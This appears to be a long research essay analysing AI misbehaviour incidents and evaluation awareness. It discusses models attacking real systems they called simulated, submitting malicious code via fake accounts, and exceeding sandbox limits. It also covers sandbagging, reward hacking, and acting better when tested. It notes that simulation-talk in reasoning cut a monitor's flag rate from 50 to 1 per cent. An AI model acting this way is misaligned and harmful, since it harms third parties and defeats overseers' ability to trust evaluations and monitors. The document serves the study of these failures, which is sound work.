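Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action in isolation, and they judged 79 per cent of these outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during its task.

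The more informative experiments used resampling, in which the researchers went back to a point in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If the model was attacking because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less. When the researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it kept acting outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45 per cent.

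After Mythos 5 read a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief therefore had some influence on its actions, but only certainty was enough to stop it. The position of a reminder about the permitted targets also mattered. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of cases when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An honest mistake about the simulation doesn't explain that drop.

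Claude Opus 4.7, in another of the incidents, needed a different explanation. It had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway. Anthropic made several changes to the transcript and measured how often the model still touched the company's systems:

| What the researchers added | Runs that touched the real system | Runs that changed data, scanned or tried to bypass security |
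|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, but evidence that access was forbidden changed it a lot. The model seems to have acted on the assumption that it had permission, which it rarely questioned. The researchers reached this interpretation without using any activations.

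### Translating activations into text

Anthropic also used two internal tools to check whether Mythos 5's statements matched its activations. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how much an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has one model that describes an activation in a paragraph and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but those descriptions can still contain invented details.

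An example from April 2026 shows the appeal of a tool that translates activations into text. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, inserted code to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and described this as tidying up. The researchers found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation, and the tool's output described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection", which conflicted with the model's own explanation. However, someone who read the whole transcript might well have suspected a cover-up too, so it matters how often the tool finds things that a careful reader misses. In an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, AI agents predicted the effects of edits no better with activation-reading tools than with the transcript alone, which is a reason for caution.

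The results for Mythos 5's PyPI run were less striking. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, the T-lens detected representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, against 8.2 per cent in a matched comparison. The chain of thought explicitly mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA's description indicated that something was real. For instance, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA described a real one.

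This could be a sign of knowledge that the model left out of its reasoning. But the systems were real, and the activations encode what they had just sent back, so a description of a "real" payment page might reflect the page more than the model's assessment of it. The 19 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA mentions reality in a simulated exercise.

Anthropic also cut the transcript off at various points after the event, inserted a question about whether Mythos 5 was doing any harm, and applied the NLA to its answers. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described the actions as harmless, the NLA repeatedly produced phrases about rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may simply have described the argument the model was writing, which was that its situation was simulated.

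For the third incident, which involved an unreleased research model, the company tried to control for this by asking the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model indicated that it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. The NLA gave a stable signal of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and in none of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison used only the other 15 answers, it is weak evidence of a difference, because at a rate of ten in 210 there is a 48 per cent chance of seeing no signal in 15 answers even if the two groups don't differ.

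Anthropic calls its internal results inconclusive on their own, and trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up questions more. That is reasonable, but the follow-up answers also had problems. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when it was promised that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent of the time.

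The chain of thought could also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, apparently because the talk of a simulation led it to judge that nothing was at risk. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

None of these internal analyses changed the model's activations. To test whether the model had unspoken doubts and whether they affected its behaviour, researchers could strengthen the representation of "this is the real internet" without altering the text, and see whether the attacks stopped. A similar method exists for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Without such an experiment, the NLA descriptions are closer to probe results than to a mechanistic explanation.

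### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in July 2026, during hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Across 122 runs with several models, AISI (2026) found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, AISI reports, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The models were deliberately given internet access in these tests, so this time the access was not the result of a configuration error.

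AISI's investigation was behavioural. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation, examined the model's reasoning and asked it about its targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though less of it.

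AISI varied the evidence by editing a summary of the model's actions so far, which it gave to the model. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall even when the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model's errors were also one-sided, in that it never wrongly argued that a target was real. If it were just bad at judging, one would expect it to do so sometimes.

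This appears to conflict with Anthropic's September finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the PyPI upload, but the two experiments concerned different incidents and put the information in different places. Anthropic's statement came immediately before the model's next action, whereas a summary covers everything the model has done. The reminder about permitted targets quickly lost its effect, so the position of the information could explain at least part of the difference.

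Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated.

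Behaviour in simulated tests can't easily show why a model acted as it did. In Anthropic's own recreation of a capture-the-flag incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. A model could produce the same figures whether it behaves well because it respects limits or because it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, given that the model in one case called a real person simulated, but it doesn't help explain good behaviour.

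### When was a change of prompt enough?

Behavioural experiments worked well when the competing explanations differed on something researchers could write into the prompt or transcript. Researchers could tell a model that shutdown takes priority, or show it a banner saying that access is forbidden. In both cases, changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour. Examining the model's internals could have shown how it processed the instruction, but wasn't necessary to find out that the instruction mattered.

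The disagreement about emergent misalignment was whether the model had acquired many separate bad habits or one new character. No single prompt can distinguish the two, because both produce bad answers to many questions. Steering one feature up and down distinguished them, at least approximately. This is the clearest of the four cases in which internal evidence settled a question that behaviour had left open, and it depended on an intervention.

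In the auditing game, the teams used internal tools differently. They used suspicious features to decide what to look for, which they could then confirm in the model's outputs or training data. Such clues can be valuable even if they are often wrong, because checking them takes little effort. For Mythos 5, the edited transcripts showed that the model's stated view of the evidence had little control over its actions. They couldn't show what the model knew but didn't say, and the internal evidence is still too weak to settle that question.

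### What in training was responsible?

The four cases look different if we ask how training caused the misbehaviour. Betley et al. and Marks et al. knew which data had caused it because they had chosen the data. For emergent misalignment, the puzzle was how such narrow data could have such a broad effect. DeepMind's shutdown experiment did not address the role of training. A clearer prompt can remove a behaviour without showing why training gave models such a strong tendency to finish their tasks.

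Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a cause, focusing on the model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, but found no single root cause. In about 0.025 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. Some of these episodes used faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The websites really were simulated, so training may have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, which would be unexpected if training consistently rewarded it.

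In an experiment, Anthropic also continued training from a midway checkpoint with a wider range of exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for instance by giving up when a task turns out to be impossible. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. The score fell to 2.8 after the extra exercises, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises but released one without them, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now regards removing them as a mistake.

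This is fairly good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models trained without them. Opus 4.7 had a slightly higher average score for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, at about 4.5 or a little more, yet it did something severely harmful in only 22 per cent of runs in the recreated exercise, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Something other than the measured bias must account for most of that difference. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks by cheating, is the main reason models differ in their attempts to escape a sandbox. As evidence, it cites a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained to cheat. In a simulated copy of another company's security incident, that version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the production models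 did.

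## What does a test score mean if the model recognises the test?

In the July 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 treated real systems as part of a simulation. Evaluators more often worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its score would then describe only its behaviour in tests. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that no finite behavioural test can rule this out, so researchers have looked for evidence inside the models.

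A model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so and then behave as it would have anyway. To show that a model recognises tests, researchers need to find that its answers or activations differ between tests and real use. They can tell whether it says so just by reading what it writes. Showing that recognition changes its behaviour takes an experiment, because a third factor could cause both. For example, a crude scenario with an obvious temptation might make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't affect the refusal.

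### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, shown transcripts of alignment tests, often identified them as tests and understood their precise purpose. But the question itself suggests that there may be a test, so a model that answers correctly might never have considered the possibility without being asked.

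A model can comment on being tested much more often than its predecessors without being noticeably better at recognising tests. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that in 16.6 per cent of AISI's scenarios, an early version of the model commented without prompting that it was being evaluated, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. When AISI asked the models to classify scenarios as tests or real use, however, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors.

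How often a model mentions testing also depends on the scenarios, so no single figure gives Sonnet 4.5's awareness rate. The model called out or refused a suspicious set-up in about 13 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits, in which another AI system plays out a scenario with it. It mentioned testing in 10 per cent of runs on a test about financial crimes and in all 50 runs on a test about sabotaging research. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58 per cent of its runs, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1.

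A change of phrasing can also raise the count. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent refusals and a new way of wording them, and less to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Researchers can use probes to look for recognition that a model doesn't mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. However, test prompts tend to be tidier and more contrived than real ones, so a probe may be detecting their style. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues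 avoided this problem by giving the model the same prompt with two different answers, one meaning "testing" and one meaning "deployment". They averaged the difference in activations over 280 prompts to get a direction, and the resulting probe scored 0.81 on new examples. But this direction might encode the meaning of the answers rather than the model's own judgement.

Anthropic also tried exaggerating the differences between two models. At each token it computed

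amplified logits = logits of Sonnet 4.5 + α × (logits of Sonnet 4.5 − logits of Sonnet 4).

If Sonnet 4.5 gives the word "test" a logit of 3 and Sonnet 4 gives it 1, amplifying the difference with α = 1 produces a logit of 5. The amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it. This suggests the information was present in Sonnet 4.5 even when its output didn't mention it. But the method amplifies every difference between the two models, including a greater tendency to talk about tests.

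### The position in late 2026

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 16.6 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, because considering a possibility is a weaker criterion than announcing it. The thought also counts as recognition only if it is rarer in real use. If Mythos 5.2 had the same suspicion in 90 per cent of real tasks, it would hardly distinguish tests from real use.

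Anthropic designed its measure for Mythos 5.2 to capture both recognition of a test and the effect of that recognition. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

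cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of how awareness changed those choices, or by how much. The objection is a good one. A judge who reads that a model "noticed a test" and then sees it refuse has an interpretation of the transcript, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. The direction isn't obvious either. Anthropic itself suggested in 2025 that earlier models might have recognised fictional tests and merely played along, in which case recognition would have made their scores worse.

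OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that it also recognised tests of dangerous biological knowledge and scored below its ability on them, which evaluators call sandbagging. Its scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, while one outside organisation found large improvements and another found mixed results. Sandbagging would explain this pattern, but so would the organisations' use of different tests. Apollo had somewhat more direct evidence of sandbagging in Sonnet 4.5, which underperformed when clues in the prompt implied that a high score would lead developers to remove the tested ability.

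Some evaluators already discount their own results. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of tests because the model so often recognised them. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes a similar statement about Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model talked about testing so much that Apollo doubted how much its tests could establish. Anthropic was less worried about Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The model mentioned testing much more than its predecessors did, and its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but the company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects".

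Training seems to be part of the reason for the increase. Feng and colleagues compared OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after each of three successive training stages. The model mentioned testing about equally often after the first stage, in which it learned from example answers, and the second, in which it learned from preferences between answers. It did so substantially more often after the third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model that learns to work out what earns a reward may also learn to notice when it is being tested, though three checkpoints of one model can't establish that this caused the increase.

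### Suppressing recognition and running the test again

Apollo noticed that Sonnet 4.5 was, at least in some cases, more likely to be honest in runs where its reasoning showed awareness of a test. To find out whether recognition actually restrained the model, Anthropic intervened on its activations:

1. Run the unmodified model on a test. Anthropic used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which offer the model a chance to do something unethical in its own interest, such as deleting evidence. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved.
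2. Find directions associated with recognising tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Another four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".
3. Steer the model away from one direction v by replacing each activation h with h − kv at every token. The researchers chose k by trial and error, to get a large effect without garbling the output.
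4. Run the same prompts again, discard any garbled transcripts, and count the misaligned actions.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with ten sparse autoencoder features chosen at random.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less. Suppressing the most effective raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to 8 or 9 per cent, while most of the others either raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent or left it unchanged. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less when suppressed, and caused no misaligned actions. If each random feature was tested on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in about 1,000 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for eight or nine in 100.

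In one scenario, company emails show that the model has been improperly sharing material with students, and that it can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete anything. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its original answer hadn't mentioned testing, so Anthropic took this as a hint that recognising a test could affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

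The effect varied a good deal between tests:

| Test | Mentions testing (unmodified) | Misaligned (unmodified) | Misaligned (directions suppressed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the sabotage test, "a few per cent" means one or a few runs out of 50, which is weak evidence of any effect. In automated audits, suppressing some directions also made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it didn't begin to pursue harmful aims of its own. The largest effects in these audits clearly exceeded those of random features.

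Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 never did worse than Sonnet 4 did without suppression. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 per cent of the honeypots and more than 40 per cent of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic reasonably concludes that recognising tests accounts for only part of the newer model's improvement. The comparison slightly favours Sonnet 4, since suppressing its recognition might have raised its rates too. However, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4.

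Steering shows what happens when someone changes a direction a lot, but it doesn't show how much that direction matters when nobody interferes. To examine that, Anthropic sampled the earlier snapshot ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among the runs that didn't mention testing, the activity of four of the features predicted which runs would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Ordinary variation in these features therefore explains little of why the snapshot behaved well on one run and badly on another.

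### Was recognition restraining the model, or did steering break something?

Anthropic lists several explanations for the extra misbehaviour. The model may have been behaving better because it recognised the test. The steering may have damaged its reasoning, or put it into a state in which it took every available action. Or the steering directions may have contained something about ethics as well as tests.

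Random features are a good check on the second explanation, at least for directions of the same strength. Anthropic matched their strength to that of the other sparse autoencoder features, but not to that of the directions from contrasting prompts, one of which produced the file deletion. Random features are a poor check on the third explanation because they rarely overlap much with refusal. Suppose a direction v is an equal mixture of recognition, e, and refusal, r, so that v = (e + r)/√2, where e and r are perpendicular unit vectors. Its overlap with refusal is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 1/√5,000, or 0.014. Steering against v would suppress refusal directly, but random steering would almost never do so. The random controls would therefore show little effect even if recognition had no influence on behaviour.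 Features from a dictionary aren't perfectly random directions, but few of them have much to do with refusal.

This kind of overlap does occur. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests, such as openness and hallucination. Feng and colleagues cite it as evidence that such vectors can change how often jailbreaks succeed because they overlap with a refusal direction. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) transferred directions from one model to another. This greatly reduced misbehaviour in six of 12 cases, but the directions failed every test of whether the effect was specific to them.

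It is also not always clear what a change in evaluation awareness consists of. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening sycophancy features in GPT-OSS-20b increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening scheming features did. A direction that changes how often a model mentions tests might therefore reflect its tendency to please the people running them.

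Feng and colleagues designed a control for the overlap with refusal. In QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, they looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences that mentioned testing and the rest of the model's reasoning. They fixed each of these neurons at its average value outside such sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced talk of testing from 12.6–51.8 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent across the models and tests in their main experiments. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, especially as they fixed more neurons.

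The control takes the change that fixing the neurons makes to an MLP block's output and removes the part along the refusal direction, with the same calculation that researchers use to erase what a probe found. The model still loses whatever else the neurons contributed, but the block's contribution to refusal stays the same. Any refusals that come back must have been lost through the direct change to the refusal direction. The researchers used this to divide up the fall in refusals on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests:

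| Part of the change | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Direct change to the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Runs that had mentioned testing | 4–10% |
| Runs that had not mentioned testing | 39–47% |

On questions where the model never mentioned testing, with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons reduced refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced them only to 54.5 per cent. Losing the written remark about a test therefore explains very little of the fall in refusals. The 39–47 per cent is an upper limit on the effect of silent recognition, because it includes the effects of any other internal changes.

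The direct half may be part of how recognition restrains the model, rather than damage. That is the case if a neuron becomes active because the model has recognised a test, and its output pushes towards refusal. If the neuron responds to dangerous requests in general, the push has nothing to do with tests. The neurons' outputs fit either account, since one promotes "test" and "testing" while another promotes "refuse" and "avoid". Running the same intervention on harmful requests from ordinary use, with no sign of a test, would help to distinguish the two accounts. If refusals fell just as much there, the intervention would be weakening refusal itself.

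Researchers can also edit the prompt to try to change how the model interprets its situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a particular marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero and worked better than steering. Stating that the model was in deployment had much less effect, presumably because people also test deployed systems. An ordinary model might not believe such a denial, or might find it suspicious. But if a denial and a steering vector have the same effect on misbehaviour, the vector's effect is less likely to come from an accidental overlap with refusal.

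General side effects also need checking. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured steering methods in 15 ways and found that none balanced intended and unintended effects better than prompting on either model it covered. Feng and colleagues' intervention left accuracy on general benchmarks unchanged, which is evidence against broad damage but not against specific damage to refusal. In their study, fixing just 1,000 neurons greatly reduced talk of testing on one benchmark and left refusals almost unchanged, which may be the most useful result for evaluators.

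### When suppressing recognition changes nothing

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. Hua, who has run similar experiments, reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering again reduced talk of testing but had little effect on misbehaviour. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, this model had not trained on prompts resembling honeypots. Hua suggests the effect may have been small because Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test to remind it to behave well. If so, its good scores are better evidence than Sonnet 4.5's.

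The null result could also mean that the model still recognised the test without saying so. Opus 4.5 still mentioned testing in some runs, and Anthropic steered only one layer in the middle of the network. Hua proposed steering several layers until the model stopped mentioning tests. A commenter replied that this might only make the model less ready to say what it had noticed, while recognition still guided its behaviour. To check this, researchers can keep the text the same and measure recognition with a separate probe. Feng and colleagues did this on prompts, before any reasoning began. Fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so about half of the reduction wasn't specific to the selected neurons.

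Small samples can miss rare misbehaviour. If a steered model does nothing wrong in 50 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 6 per cent. With 100 such runs, the limit is about 3 per cent.

A model could also have learned to behave well in a familiar kind of scenario without representing it as a test. Suppose training taught it never to delete files when an email mentions an audit. Suppressing the model's representation that it is being tested wouldn't change that habit, and the habit might not extend to a real opportunity to misbehave of a different kind. Hua therefore argues that developers shouldn't train on artificial honeypots if they also use them as tests.

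Researchers can check whether steering reveals test-dependent behaviour by trying it on a model trained to behave that way. Hua and colleagues trained models to act differently in evaluation and deployment, then used steering to bring out the deployment behaviour on prompts that would normally trigger the evaluation behaviour. If steering reveals no such difference in another model, that result is more reassuring when the same procedure has succeeded on a model trained this way. A naturally trained model may still represent its recognition of a test differently from one trained to show the difference.

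### How much should a good score count?

Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If it would act the same way in real use, its rate of misbehaviour there is probably below 0.3 per cent. But if it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the runs, only 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 40 runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a rate of about 7 per cent. Even this is optimistic, because the model may have recognised the test in some of the 40 without saying so, and the 40 may be the scenarios with the least temptation to misbehave.

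Steering can recover some of the lost evidence. In the honeypot tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios without steering, and in up to 8 or 9 per cent when steering partly suppressed recognition. Zero is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave under the same temptations in a setting it took to be real. The higher figure isn't a forecast for real use either, since it could be too high if steering directly weakened the model's ethics, or too low if some recognition survived. If misbehaviour stays at zero after researchers have confirmed that recognition fell, and the same method works on a model with planted misbehaviour, they can give the original score most of its usual weight.

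A large rise under steering doesn't show that the model set out to deceive anyone. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's view that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The company still rightly calls the effect a problem, because a model that needs the reminder won't get it in real use. Scores on dangerous abilities, by contrast, need correcting upwards, because a model that recognises those tests might hide what it can do.

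More realistic tests would reduce the need for such corrections. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts but doesn't intend to rely on realism alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, low measured awareness is only weak evidence that a good score can be trusted, and evaluators have a reason to run the suppression experiment even on tests that the model never mentions recognising.

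## Should an explanation start from behaviour or from mechanism?

Anthropic's researchers started from behaviour when they tested Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots. The model got a perfect score, and they then looked inside it to find out how far to trust that score. Other projects start inside the network, by listing its components and working out what each one does. The starting point affects what researchers look for, and neuroscientists argued about where to start before interpretability researchers did.

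### The same dispute in neuroscience

In 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues complained that neuroscientists had become preoccupied with circuits because new techniques made it easy to record from neurons and switch them on and off. They argued that nobody can understand what a circuit is for without first studying the behaviour it serves. For instance, an ostrich feather examined by itself gives no hint that flight exists. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) apply this argument to language models.

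Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they generate. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers mapped this response in detail by applying signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produce local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in the earlier experiments.

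The fish example shows that what an experiment on a mechanism can find depends on its inputs. Likewise, patching can find only the mechanisms that the chosen prompts engage. The example doesn't show that studying behaviour can replace studying mechanism, because the researchers still had to study the fish's nervous system to find the filter.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game, even though transistors form simple devices, such as adders, that any program can use. A researcher who knew nothing about computers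 might have mistaken one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor". They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it.

Part of the trouble was that the experimenters chose whole games as the behaviour to study. Short programs that each used one instruction, such as adding two numbers, would have revealed far more about an adder. But choosing those programs requires some idea of how the chip is organised, which the experimenters were supposed to be finding out.

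The study also weakens a common argument for optimism. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues against sceptics that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The chip had all these properties, and Jonas and Kording could record everything in their simulation of it, but they still learned little about how it processes information. Researchers with complete access can run better experiments, but they still have to work out which ones to run.

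### Logging a model's beliefs and goals

People usually explain one another's actions by what they believe and want. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as believing that it is raining. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes looking for them in AI systems and challenges researchers to build a "thought logger". It would take as input the facts about a system's algorithm, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes, such as the goal of winning the current game of chess.

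A complete log may be impossible, because a system could have infinitely many attitudes. Someone who believes that a room contains fewer than 10 people arguably also believes that it contains fewer than 11, fewer than 12 and so on. Chalmers wants the log to include reasons and, where possible, the mechanism responsible for each attitude.

To build a thought logger, researchers need a rule for when something inside a network counts as a belief. Friedman and Duede describe the usual approach, which is to list what beliefs do and check whether some internal representation does the same. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, for example, require the representation to be generally accurate, cohere with the system's other representations, work across different subjects and guide what the system does. Most researchers have looked for such representations by training probes to separate true statements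 from false ones.

Early probes of this kind worked on the statements they were trained on but failed on negations. Later work suggests why. It found two directions in activation space: a general truth direction g, and a direction p whose sign also depends on whether the statement is negated. In a simplified version, the values are:

| Statement | g | p | g + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 1 | 2 |
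| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both g and g + p perfectly separate true affirmative statements from false ones, so training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't favour g over g + p. A probe that learns g + p can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

### Belief or acceptance?

Training on negated statements can fix that problem, but Friedman and Duede raise another that they think is harder. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer preparing a case may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. Unlike belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, acceptance can depend on what is at stake.

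A proposition that a system accepts without believing it can still guide action, fit with other propositions and appear across many subjects, so an internal state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements without being a belief. To tell acceptance from belief, an investigator has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish the two, and they recommend observing what a model does across varied contexts.

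They treat the conversation as a language model's environment, which researchers can vary in at least four ways: by changing the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, or how much of the earlier conversation the model still has. They also call for "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false. In one study they cite, researchers asked models for their opinions on questions such as a ban on single-use plastics and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This is useful to know before deploying a model for long conversations, whether or not it has beliefs.

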